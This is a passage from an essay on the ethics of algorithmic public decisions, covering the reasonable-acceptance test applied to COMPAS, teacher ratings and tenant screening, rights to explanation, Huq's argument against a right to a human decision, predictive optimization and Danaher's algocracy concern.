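*Relative burden* concerns how a system distributes burdens among people. A burden counts against a system if it is arbitrary, reflects a distinction that nobody could justify, or adds to a group's existing disadvantage. IMPACT rated fewer teachers as high-performing in the poorest ward than in the wealthiest, and teachers from minority groups tended to work in the poorer schools. Rubel, Castro and Pham had earlier listed only reliability, responsibility and stakes, in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (2020). They do not add fairness as a further condition, because they think we conclude that a system is fair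 by arguing about these other matters.

### The verdict on COMPAS

Rubel and colleagues think the court's use of COMPAS to sentence Eric Loomis also fails the test. They describe the tool as moderately reliable, citing a study by researchers associated with Northpointe that put its accuracy at about 68%. This figure probably means that when one person in a pair reoffended and the other did not, the reoffender had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

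Rubel and colleagues put more weight on responsibility. The COMPAS questionnaire covers how old the defendant was when his parents separated, whether he grew up with foster parents, whether a parent or sibling has been in jail, and whether friends or family in his neighbourhood have been victims of crime. He chose none of these. He has some control over other items, such as his job and housing, but they think a court should not hold him responsible for those when it sentences him. They do not want to ban every such factor, since luck already affects sentences, for example through who gets arrested, but a system becomes harder to accept as it uses more of them.

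The same answers are much easier to accept when a corrections department uses them to plan support. A man whose father was addicted to drugs might get a place in a treatment programme partly because of that answer. The stakes are lower and he may benefit, although closer supervision can also restrict his freedom.

This account also explains how using COMPAS could have wronged Loomis without lengthening his sentence. The wrong would be judging him by a procedure that he or other defendants could not reasonably accept. A sceptic may reply that if the score changed nothing, the court did not judge him by it.

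Relative burden was the subject of a public dispute about COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were unbiased because they satisfied *calibration*, which here meant that Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate. A simplified example from Rubel and colleagues shows that both claims can be true at once.

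| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 200, of whom 160 reoffend | 50, of whom 40 reoffend |
| Rated low-risk | 100, of whom 20 reoffend | 100, of whom 20 reoffend |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 40 of 300 (13%) | 10 of 150 (7%) |

The scores are calibrated, because a high rating means an 80% chance of reoffending for either group and a low rating means a 20% chance. But a larger share of the Black defendants are rated high, so a larger share are also rated high and don't reoffend. Rubel and colleagues add that the difference might arise because police stop and search Black people more often, although both groups use drugs at similar rates.

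Rubel and colleagues compare this with an imaginary tool that makes mistakes about white defendants as often as about Black ones. Black defendants would be no better off with it and white defendants would be worse off, yet they find it less objectionable. They conclude that an uneven burden is objectionable in itself. But they also assume that the police in the second example have stopped discriminating, so a reader who objects only to the first example may be objecting to the police rather than to the uneven burden.

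Loomis is white, so he did not bear this extra burden. Rubel and colleagues still count it against COMPAS, because the test requires that everyone subject to a system could accept it, and some Black defendants could not accept COMPAS.

### What people are owed in information

A system could satisfy all four conditions and still leave people without the reasons for a decision. In July 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted him to move into her flat, and the building's manager had him screened with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product. The report listed him as having a disqualifying criminal record but did not give the date, nature or outcome of any charge. He had never been convicted of a crime. The manager turned him down without knowing what Mikhail was supposed to have done, so his mother had no specific accusation to answer.

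Rubel and colleagues identify two ways this wronged her. It limited her *practical agency*, her ability to act on her values, because had she known the details, she could have pointed out that her son had no conviction. It also limited her *cognitive agency*, her ability to understand important events in her life and decide what to think of them. Even after it was too late to change the result, she had reason to want to know that a program had assessed her son without accounting for his condition.

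A person may need technical detail to challenge a result, but only the main factors and the system's known weaknesses to understand it. Rubel and colleagues think the judge's explanation of his own reasons largely gave Loomis what he needed to understand his sentence. To decide whether to appeal, Loomis also needed to know whether the data were right, whether the tool was valid for someone like him and what would have changed his score.

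People can also have a claim to get false data about them corrected. One company that held wrong records about Catherine Taylor had a policy of never changing a record in response to a reported error. Houston's school district, which used a value-added model to dismiss teachers, refused to correct mistakes because it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

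Stronger considerations, such as the cost of providing the information, can outweigh any of these claims. The claim to information for practical purposes applies only where a system restricts a person's options in an important part of life and the information would help her correct or lessen the effect. Rubel and colleagues add these limits partly to answer the objection that people would otherwise be entitled to an explanation of every song Spotify recommends.

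The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh reaches similar conclusions through a different argument. Her paper *The right to explanation* starts with Josef K., the character in Kafka's *The Trial* who is arrested and eventually executed without ever learning the charge. He lacks what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to give his views on the rules, plan his life around them, and hold officials to account for mistakes. She argues that people need this ability wherever an institution they cannot avoid has power over them. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the law.

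Vredenburgh thinks an explanation should give the rules behind a decision. Someone who wants to qualify for a loan needs to know what borrowers generally have to do to meet the lender's rule. Someone who wants to challenge a refusal needs the rule and the main reasons for having it, because evidence alone is often not enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint, but Vredenburgh points out that most applicants with the same information would not have known they had grounds for one.

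She also considers whether such a right would cost too much. An explanation simple enough for everyone to follow might be useless, while a detailed one for each person would be very expensive. She answers that institutions owe people only a general description of the rules, with free experts to help them use it. Even a general description can expose a mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a fruit picker earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, when she claimed benefits. The calculation would give her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, even those when she earned nothing. The picker could spot this mistake from one sentence about the method, without seeing any code.

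Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a notice from MINT, the research group both are affiliated with. Explanations are not always the most useful remedy. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's convictions may care more about a quick correction than about how the program matches names.

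### What Keith White could have lost

Keith White had no control over the judge who set his bail, and the Reasonable Endorsement Test does not imply that he should have had any. But a defendant can understand, contest and adapt to a decision without controlling it. If a secret formula had set the same bail, White could have lost these abilities. Suppose the formula had counted another man's missed court date against him. If a judge had mentioned the date at the hearing, White's lawyer could have objected, but with the formula the lawyer would have seen only the bail amount.

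An accurate and fair program could cause the same loss. Vaassen argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* that opacity threatens people's autonomy by hiding important ways they could affect the result. If a letter from an employer would have lowered White's bail, he could have asked for one, but only if he knew it mattered.

This answers the baseline problem more specifically than the stakes view does, but the answer depends on what the human alternative is like. A judge who sets bail in two minutes and gives no reasons does little to help a defendant understand the decision. By contrast, the PSA's published tables show the invented 22-year-old which facts added points. He can avoid more points by coming to court, and he can understand how his age affects his score even though he can't change his age.

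Rubel and colleagues say that the best baseline for judging whether an algorithmic system restricts someone's practical agency is a world without that system. For White, that baseline is the hearing he would otherwise have had, good or bad. Replacing a judge who gives no reasons with a public points table could therefore increase a defendant's agency.

### Tenant screening and street lamps

The screening score that led to Mary Louis being refused a flat does badly on most of the conditions. Its reliability is doubtful if, as she claimed, it did not account for her housing voucher. The voucher would have covered most of the rent, so leaving it out would tend to overstate the risk of unpaid rent.

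An applicant may be responsible for some of her debts, but others can come from an illness or a lost job. Catherine Taylor was responsible for none of the crimes in her report. The stakes are high, and if the score disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic applicants, as the plaintiffs claimed, it also added to disadvantages these groups already face in housing. Since the management company heard no appeals, even a full explanation of the score would not have helped Louis change the result.

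But landlords have reasonable interests too, and an applicant cannot fairly demand that a landlord ignore a history of unpaid rent. Louis could probably have accepted a program that checked her rent payments, counted her voucher and let her correct mistakes, even if it sometimes decided against her. Automated screening can therefore be acceptable under this test, but many of the ways companies have carried it out are not.

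An ordinary automated lighting schedule easily meets the standard of what residents could reasonably accept. The controller is reliable enough, and its mistakes usually do residents little harm. Responsibility is barely an issue because the controller doesn't assess anyone's conduct. Residents need to know little more than where to report a fault.

A lighting schedule could most easily fail the condition of relative burden. Suppose a city saves money by dimming streetlights at 10 p.m. in its poorest district and at 1 a.m. everywhere else. People in that district who walk home from late shifts would face more danger than people elsewhere, in addition to being poorer. They could reasonably object, even though no program has judged any of them and the risk on a single night is small.

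### Whether the test is about computers

The people walking home in the dark would have the same complaint if a city employee turned the lights off by hand at ten every night. A head teacher who calculated the IMPACT scores on paper and fired the same teachers would wrong them just as much. Under this test, a bad human procedure is wrong for the same reasons as a bad automated one, so the test may not explain what is wrong with automation in particular.

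Rubel and colleagues largely accept this. They use the technologies as case studies that make certain moral problems vivid, not as the source of a new kind of problem. Vredenburgh likewise notes that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms. In *Explanation and Agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) start from a general right to an explanation whenever people do not understand choices that significantly affect them, and derive the right to an explanation of automated decisions from it.

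One reason to pay special attention to computers, according to Rubel and colleagues, is that people have much more experience understanding other people than understanding software. An applicant may suspect that a letting agent disliked her, but she is less likely to guess that a program has confused her with a woman in another state. This is a difference of degree, and a landlord could remove much of it by explaining the result.

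On this view, the use of a computer is not the important difference between bail and street lamps. Anyone who would still object to an accurate, fair and well-explained bail program needs another argument, such as Tasioulas's claim that somebody must answer for each ruling.

### How much depends on "reasonably"

Two people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether a defendant could reasonably accept it. The PSA gives the 22-year-old two points for his age, which he cannot change, so he might say no one should have to accept such a rule. An older defendant might reply that a tool without those points would be less accurate and could overstate the risk that older people pose. Scanlon recommends comparing their burdens, but this settles the matter only if there is a way to weigh extra supervision for many young men against wrongful detention for a few older ones.

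Rubel and colleagues admit that they cannot give an informative general account of what it is reasonable to ask of people, because it varies too much between settings. They also think other principles based on respect for autonomy would give the same verdicts in the cases they discuss, and that a critic should show why a different principle explains those cases better. This is a fair defence of choosing their principle over its rivals, but it doesn't help a court decide whether to count age.

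The word "reasonably" also makes the verdict depend on the alternatives. Rubel and colleagues explain that, for Scanlon, it can be unreasonable to reject an arrangement if the alternatives would burden others at least as much and would not be much better overall, and they intend their own wording in a similar sense. Whether a teacher could reasonably reject IMPACT therefore depends partly on how well head teachers would have judged her without it. Rubel and colleagues show that IMPACT had serious flaws, but they do not compare its mistakes with those of head teachers, whose favouritism was one reason to adopt it. Nor do they compare COMPAS with how often a judge working alone would be right. If judges did much worse, a defendant might reasonably prefer the flawed score.

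The four conditions can also conflict, and Rubel and colleagues assign them no weights. They agree with the Wisconsin court that COMPAS could take Loomis's sex into account, because men commit certain crimes more often and a score that ignored this could overstate the risk that women pose. But nobody is responsible for their sex, so using it makes the tool more reliable but also counts against the tool. They say whether sex should affect a sentence depends on a theory of criminal punishment, which the test does not supply.

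They describe the conditions as necessary but not sufficient for respecting people, and say that the list is incomplete. Yet their example of private feedback for teachers suggests that an unreliable system can be acceptable when little depends on it. It is more natural to read reliability, responsibility and relative burden as requirements that get stricter as the stakes rise. Even on this reading, a county might have to choose between a bail tool that predicts better because it uses facts about a defendant's parents and one that uses only court records but leads to more people being jailed by mistake. The stakes are the same for both, and the test does not determine which one defendants could reasonably accept.

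## The case against a special right to a human decision

Even if every defendant could reasonably accept a bail tool, some might still want a judge. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, who teaches law at the University of Chicago, asks whether the law should guarantee them one. He accepts that many people feel they are losing control of important decisions to machines, and that many government tools are badly flawed. But he argues that neither fact gives people a general right to a human decision.

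Huq argues that, to have any effect, a right to a human decision must require a person to consider the case after the software has classified the individual. People already choose what kind of model to build, select its data and adjust its results, so a right that human involvement at any stage could satisfy would change nothing. He then asks why involvement after classification should matter so much. He considers only decisions that governments make in large numbers and can base on past data, such as those about bail and welfare.

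### Accuracy

People wrongly refused by a computer often think that a human would have got it right, as the housing official eventually did for Catherine Taylor. Huq replies that the law requires a system that keeps errors acceptably rare, not a correct decision in every case. Courts, for example, require proof beyond reasonable doubt knowing that they will still convict some innocent people. Huq thinks software often makes fewer errors than officials at tasks that either could do, possibly including bail, though he notes that researchers dispute whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person. Where software is more accurate, a concern for accuracy counts against the right to a human decision.

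But a tool can make fewer mistakes than an official and still make too many. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of software that predicts which children are at risk of abuse. These tools typically rank a child who later suffers abuse above one who does not about 70% to 80% of the time. A family that loses a child because of a false alarm will take little comfort that a caseworker would have been wrong more often. This objection weakens Huq's case for the software, but it doesn't support a right to the caseworker's less accurate prediction. It suggests that perhaps an agency should not remove children based on predictions at all.

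### Being heard

Many people want a hearing even if it won't change the result. Huq doubts that American law values personal participation for its own sake, since most defendants speak through lawyers and those who represent themselves must follow strict procedures. He also denies that a human hearing is always more dignified. In a crowded court or benefits office, a powerful stranger may discuss a person's failings in public, judge him in a minute or two and take a dislike to him. A program would spare him that. Huq also argues that nobody can have a right to mercy, because mercy is discretionary. This reply is incomplete, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon can still petition someone who is able to grant one, and a defendant might reasonably want the same opportunity.

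A more practical reason for a hearing is that people can provide information about themselves that the software lacks. Huq accepts this, but argues that a right of appeal to a human could increase mistakes. Suppose a housing agency's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Of those 50, 40 appeal, along with 200 of the people whom the software rightly refused. If the official who hears appeals is right 90% of the time, she corrects 36 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, leaving 16 fewer overall. If she is right 80% of the time, she corrects 32 and makes 40, leaving 8 more. Each new mistake may give a place to someone ineligible while an eligible family waits.

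Huq adds that whether people appeal probably depends more on their wealth and education than on the merits of their case. He also notes that after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, nearly doubling in some places. He thinks an agency should improve its software and audit it regularly instead of correcting one case at a time, because individual corrections can delay a repair that would help everyone.

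However, a system can have both appeals and audits, and an audit next year does not help someone who needs a flat now. Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant because the law fixes in advance which facts count. But Taylor wanted the agency to stop attributing a stranger's crimes to her, not to consider a new kind of fact. A fixed rule produces the wrong result when applied to false records.

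Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan object more broadly to Huq's comparison of software with an individual official, whose mind is also hard to inspect. They point out that software usually replaces a bureaucracy. Bureaucracies have procedures for hearing evidence and correcting errors because individual officials are unreliable, and automation often removes these procedures. In one automated system for allocating home care, a form asked whether the person had any foot problems. The assessor recorded none, because the person was an amputee. The agency could add a question about amputation, but its staff cannot anticipate every such case, so someone has to be able to receive information that the form has no place for.

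This argument justifies a way to submit evidence and have it acted on. It justifies human review only where software cannot do this well, so it supports a narrower right than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Reasons and individual treatment

Some people object to computer decisions because they think a government should give reasons when it uses its power over someone. Huq observes that governments often give none. The Supreme Court declines to hear most cases without explanation, and police officers seldom write a justification for each street stop. He also thinks automated decisions have reasons, which the designers supplied beforehand by choosing the data and the goal. These choices may protect people better than a judge's reasons, since nobody can quietly change them to suit a particular defendant.

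Giving no reasons may be wrong, so the fact that it is common proves little. And Tasioulas's argument implies that the reasons for adopting a rule do not show that anyone applied it properly to the person in question.

A related complaint is that software judges people by what others like them have done. Huq answers that humans generalise too. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan largely agree, and give the example of car insurance. An insurer charges a careful driver more because she owns a red sports car, a type of car that is often in accidents. Her price may fall if she installs a device that records her driving, but only because the insurer then compares her with drivers who brake and turn as she does. She wanted the insurer to use more relevant information, but any insurer must compare her with other people to predict whether she will have an accident.

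Huq accepts one exception, which he explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now and infers this from how often the screen is blue. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. If courts punished people on evidence like the owner's, obeying the law would not protect anyone from punishment, so the threat of punishment would deter less. Huq concludes that general statistics are a poor basis for blaming people for past acts but can be a proper basis for predictions, including those in bail and parole decisions.

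This distinction is less convincing for jail than for the seat-belt and vaccination rules he offers as comparisons. Those rules impose a small burden on nearly everyone, whereas detention imposes a severe one on one person for the benefit of others. A man in jail before trial may not care that the court is detaining him because of a prediction and not as a punishment.

### Effects beyond the single case

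Requiring a human to decide might also benefit society by discouraging governments from overusing powers that automation makes easier to exercise. Huq suggests, for example, that keeping a person in control of armed drones might lead to fewer attacks. Human decisions could also keep the law flexible, since judges develop legal rules as they meet new situations. Huq finds some of these concerns reasonable but thinks they support human decisions only in particular settings. He doubts that individuals, each deciding separately whether to use a right, could do much to limit the power of a government or a large company.

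A right can still be useful when it isn't sufficient by itself. Mary Louis could not have reformed tenant screening alone, but she and the other plaintiffs used their right to sue to make SafeRent change its product. Huq also tests each argument separately, by whether it justifies a general right. Several arguments that fail this test might together justify a limited right, such as one for people facing jail, where mistakes are severe, information is often missing and the state holds the power.

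### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software would have to avoid relying on flawed training data and meet the usual industry standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves most of the detail to later work.

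Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, as in the dispute over COMPAS, to mean that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk of doing something go on to do it. Suppose a screening program gives 200 applicants a 30% risk of falling behind on rent, and landlords accept all of them, so every outcome is known. If the program is calibrated, about 60 of them will fall behind.

| Applicants given a 30% risk | Number | Fall behind | Actual rate |
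|---|---|---|---|
| With a housing voucher | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Without a voucher | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| **Everyone** | **200** | **60** | **30%** |

The score is calibrated for the whole group but not for either half of it, so checking only the bottom row would not reveal the error. If a landlord rejects anyone with a predicted risk above 25%, the error denies voucher holders a home, because their real risk is only 15%.

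Calibration is also too weak a standard by itself. A program that gave every applicant a 30% risk without reading any files would pass the test on the bottom row, but it could not help a landlord choose between them. Huq's broader meaning is therefore more useful than the statistical one, but vaguer. The industry's usual standards may be low, and a rejected applicant could hardly prove on her own that a program's training data were flawed. Huq's doubts about whether individuals can use rights against powerful institutions also apply to his own proposal, which he expects to require regulation as well as lawsuits.

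### The limits Huq accepts

Huq thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little past data or nothing measurable to predict. If no good measure of job performance exists, for instance, an employer should not let a program evaluate its workers. He mentions similar criticisms of tools that predict violence or rate teachers.

He also excludes decisions with a moral component "until it is possible to settle morals by machine". This seems to bring back the distinction he set out to reject between decisions for humans and decisions for computers. It also resembles Weizenbaum's view that computers should not be given tasks that demand wisdom.

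Huq could answer that he denies only that individuals have a *right* to a human decision, and that he excludes moral questions because machines are not equipped to answer them. On this reading, software can estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court, and officials decide how great a risk justifies jail. If officials decide this in advance for everyone, as New Jersey's largely do in their grid, no judge would need to make a new moral decision about each defendant.

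The division works only if officials can foresee every morally relevant fact. If a defendant missed court because he was caring for a dying parent, someone has to decide whether that should count, and on Huq's own account a machine should not. The limit therefore requires a human decision when a case raises a moral question the rules do not settle. The defendant has an obvious interest in getting that decision, so it is hard to see why he shouldn't have a right to it. This right would not extend to every bail hearing.

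Technology has also made the limit harder to explain as technical. In 2020 Huq wrote that nobody was suggesting machine learning could answer ethical questions. Language models now answer them readily, and people disagree about whether the answers deserve any authority. Anyone who still wants to reserve moral decisions for humans needs an argument about who should make them, such as those offered by Tasioulas and by Engin and colleagues. Huq hoped to avoid relying on such an argument.

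### From better decisions to a duty to automate

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's argument and summarises it as a case for a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions. He cites eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers as evidence that people can come to like automation. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

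However, people choose to shop on eBay, and both sides of a sale want roughly the same things from the tool: a quick answer and a fair price. A defendant has no such choice and may disagree with the prosecutor about what would make a bail decision better. Much of the dispute about bail is over what "better" means, and a right to a better decision is useful only after someone has settled that.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further than Coglianese. She argues that people should have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, that institutions should sometimes have a duty to use it, and that the law should occasionally forbid humans to intervene. She complains that lawmakers require more human control as the stakes rise, even where the evidence favours machines. Regulators, she says, should compare humans and machines on six matters:

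- current performance, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how many people each can serve
- how well each can explain a decision
- how easily others can trace failures
- how likely each is to improve
- who is liable for harm

One of her examples comes from aviation. Aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. The duty to automate is easy to accept here, because everyone on board wants the same thing and instruments can measure whether the autopilot achieves it. Another example is a proposal by the legal scholar Colleen Chien that governments automatically clear the criminal records of people who are legally entitled to have them cleared. Many of them never apply, and an old conviction can keep them from getting a flat. Automation would give these people more control over their lives, and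 requiring an official to consider each case would mainly delay that benefit.

Lobel also cites COMPAS as an example and says the evidence shows that such tools reduce racial bias overall, a claim that is much more contested than the one about autopilots. Her six comparisons consider whether anyone has to answer for a decision only as a matter of legal liability. People who think that a judge owes a defendant a personal justification would say she has left out the most important comparison.

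Flint, Michigan, got worse results after it rejected a better tool. After lead contaminated the city's water, officials had to find the homes with dangerous pipes, but the records were poor, so researchers built a machine-learning model to predict where the pipes were. Alexis Madrigal reported in The Atlantic in 2019 that crews inspected 8,833 homes in 2017, while the city was using the model, and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using it. Crews then dug at 10,531 properties and found lead pipes at 1,567, or about 15%. Huq cites Flint as a community that preferred human decisions to more effective automated ones.

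Some families with lead pipes probably waited longer because of the change. But the residents had some reason for their demand. Officials had assured them that the water was safe, and a family whose house the crew skipped had only a prediction to rely on. Digging up whole blocks gave each household on the block a definite answer and the same treatment as its neighbours. It didn't give anyone an individual human judgement, since a computer could have followed the same simple rule. The city could have kept the model and offered a later inspection to every home it ranked low.

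Flint's water pipes are also an unusually favourable case for prediction. What a pipe is made of is already fixed, digging reveals it, and a prediction doesn't change it. None of this is true of predictions about how a defendant will behave.

### Whether to decide by prediction at all

*Predictive optimization* means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about them on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues introduced the term in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They argue that such systems have recurring flaws that better technology can't easily fix, and conclude that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them. In the 2024 published version, which draws on 387 reports, articles and other sources, they argue that these systems fail even by their own standards. Huq sees no reason for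 a presumption against machines in the areas that suit them, so the disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof.

One flaw is that a program may predict something other than what the institution wants to know. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a health-care system that wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Its software predicted each patient's cost instead. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they received less care, so the program underestimated their needs. Criminal justice tools have a similar problem because they usually predict arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on who commits crimes.

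Even a correct prediction may not be enough for an official to decide what to do. Suppose a program correctly identifies a defendant as being at high risk of missing court. Jail would bring him to court, but so might a text message or a bus ticket, and his risk score does not show which would work. Huq himself mentions a study of hip replacements in which software could identify patients likely to live long enough to benefit, but not those the operation would help most. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), who include all four critics of predictive optimization, note that many automated decision systems are designed to solve prediction problems. A court has to choose an action, so it needs to know what each action would cause.

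Some events are also very hard for anyone to predict. A person may commit a crime because an opportunity arose, and no amount of data about his past would have revealed that he would. Other events may be predictable from facts that a person can't change, and a court that relies on those facts takes away some of his control over his future, even if the prediction is accurate.

These criticisms apply to the Public Safety Assessment as well as to more complex software, since a clerk who adds up its points by hand is still applying a rule built for prediction. But a judge who guesses whether a defendant will flee is also making a prediction, often with less evidence. The criticisms therefore give little support to a right to a human decision. They better support basing fewer decisions on forecasts, for example by releasing most defendants unless they have done something specific that justifies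 detention, or by offering flats in order of application.

Rules that officials write without prediction also have weaknesses. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on how US housing authorities choose whom to help. Many authorities put veterans ahead of households that spend a large share of their income on rent, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's purpose. The officials may have had good reasons, but they rarely stated them. Anyone building a predictive model would have had to specify what it was for, and others could then have disputed that choice openly.

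### What people say they want

Early research found that many people dislike the idea of being judged by software. In 2018 Reuben Binns and colleagues gave volunteers descriptions of decisions such as loan refusals and asked how just the decisions seemed. Their paper takes its title from a participant's complaint that the process was "reducing a human being to a percentage". Some participants thought it was unfair in itself to use past data about other people to make an important decision. The researchers also compared several ways of explaining a decision and found no single best one.

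In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to read about legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge and rate how fair they were. Participants generally rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret, and an AI proceeding with these features could seem as fair as a human one without them. Participants seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they believed only a human could understand the person's point of view. The cases were imaginary, however, and someone facing jail might answer differently.

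More recent surveys suggest that opinion depends heavily on the task. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked roughly 5,000 US adults what role AI should play in various activities. About three-quarters accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% accepted one in searching for fraud in benefit claims, but most wanted AI to have no role in governing the country. The 70% figure is surprisingly high, given how badly a false accusation can harm a claimant, though people who accept a small role for AI may still expect an official to make the final decision. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

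In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about two-thirds of respondents said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were procedures for appealing against its decisions. People can want a way to appeal without wanting a human to make every initial decision.

### Whether a preference creates a right

If people prefer human judges because they think humans are more accurate, evidence could show that they are mistaken, and their preference would then be a poor basis for a permanent right. Lobel reports experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide, and thinks the law should help people overcome such attitudes instead of reinforcing them. Huq suspects that the desire for human contact is partly habit, and that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

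But a preference can deserve respect even if it is unwise. A patient who understands the risks may choose a less accurate doctor because she wants to talk to a person, and she bears most of the risk herself. This gives her a claim to the choice, even if nobody else wants it, for the same reason that she may refuse treatment altogether. A defendant's choice affects other people more. If a less accurate judge releases a defendant who then commits an assault, much of the harm from the defendant's choice falls on the victim.

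Public preferences also matter because courts depend on people's willingness to obey them. If most citizens thought automated bail hearings were unfair, a government would have a good reason to keep human judges. That reason would disappear if opinion changed, whereas a right is supposed to protect a person even when most people no longer care. Supporters of a right to a human decision therefore need to show that the preference reflects an interest people would still have after learning how well humans and computers make these decisions. The offenders who told Mandeep Dhami that they preferred a human judge may have had such an interest, but she does not say in her remark what it was.

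A government could instead let people choose. The Biden White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which had no legal force, said people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". This would give benefits claimants control that neither compulsory automation nor a compulsory interview provides. Someone who fears an official's contempt could use the program, and someone with unusual circumstances could ask for a caseworker. Choice works less well for bail, because defendants and their lawyers would soon learn whether the judge or the program released more people, and would choose that one.

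## The objection that judging decisions one by one misses a loss of public control

Letting people opt out of a program may protect them in their own cases, but it gives voters no say over which programs a government buys or what those programs do. Some writers think a society can lose control of its institutions through many automated systems that each look harmless. If they are right, anyone who sorts decisions into dangerous ones, such as bail, and harmless ones, such as street lighting, will miss part of the problem.

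Their view suggests another answer to the question about Keith White. If a program had set the same $7,500 bail, he might have lost nothing as a defendant, but he and his neighbours might have lost some of their power as citizens to decide how courts set bail.

### Government that citizens cannot follow

*The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), by the legal philosopher John Danaher, takes the word *algocracy* from the sociologist A. Aneesh. Aneesh used it for organisations in which algorithms steer what people do, as prices do in markets and rules do in bureaucracies. Danaher uses it for systems in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. This can happen even if officials keep their jobs and no machine seizes power.

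Many people worry that such systems collect data about them in secret. Danaher's own concern is opacity, meaning that people could not understand how a system works even if nobody hid it from them. His argument has three steps:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate, meaning that it has the right to bind people, only if they can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
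3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses. Warehouse staff traditionally kept similar goods together, so anyone could work out where to find a book. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to any shelf with space and records its barcode, so very different products sit side by side. Workers fill orders by following routes that the software plots. Everyone understands that the system is meant to waste less space and move goods faster, but nobody could run the warehouse without the software. He fears that governments could gradually reach the same position by starting with simple programs that work well and replacing them with ones harder to follow.

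A taxpayer may have good reason to dispute an audit, while a warehouse worker has little reason to question where a book is. On this account, citizens must therefore be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so, though they need not understand every detail.

Companies and governments often keep those factors secret, and machine-learning systems can produce results that even their programmers cannot explain. Results are also hard to explain because each new program usually depends on older ones by other teams. Suppose a benefits office uses one program to check identities, another to match income records and a third to stop suspicious payments. A claimant's payment might stop even though each program correctly handled whatever the previous one supplied. An official who reviewed the programs separately could approve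 all three, and nobody would be able to tell the claimant what went wrong.

The second step of the argument is not true of every system. It fits COMPAS, whose weights are secret, much better than the PSA, whose points tables are public. Governments often accept opacity when they choose a product, and they could choose differently.

Danaher does not want governments to dismantle these systems. They can help collect taxes and manage electricity grids, and some may be less biased than officials. He considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems, but doubts that this would help much. Companies and governments would still hold most of the data, somebody else would have to design the assistant, and people might simply do what it advised. He also cites chess teams that pair a person with a computer, where a top player can be a handicap because he overrules the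 computer too often. Personal AI assistants are now widely available, which makes the idea more practical than in 2016. But a claimant who asks a chatbot to explain her fraud score is relying on a second system that she cannot inspect either.

Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, considers Danaher's argument too simple. In his view, opacity does not make government illegitimate by itself, but does when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and an algorithm does not seem to be the kind of thing that has such duties. He concludes that standards designed for human rulers apply less forcefully to algorithms, and that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate.

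This criticism is strongest against an imagined state in which algorithms govern by themselves. In the bail and housing aid cases, a court or an agency chose the software and has duties to the public whatever software it uses. If the software is too opaque for the agency to explain a refusal it has a duty to explain, even Volkov's account seems to allow that something has gone wrong.

### Who has the right to hold the power

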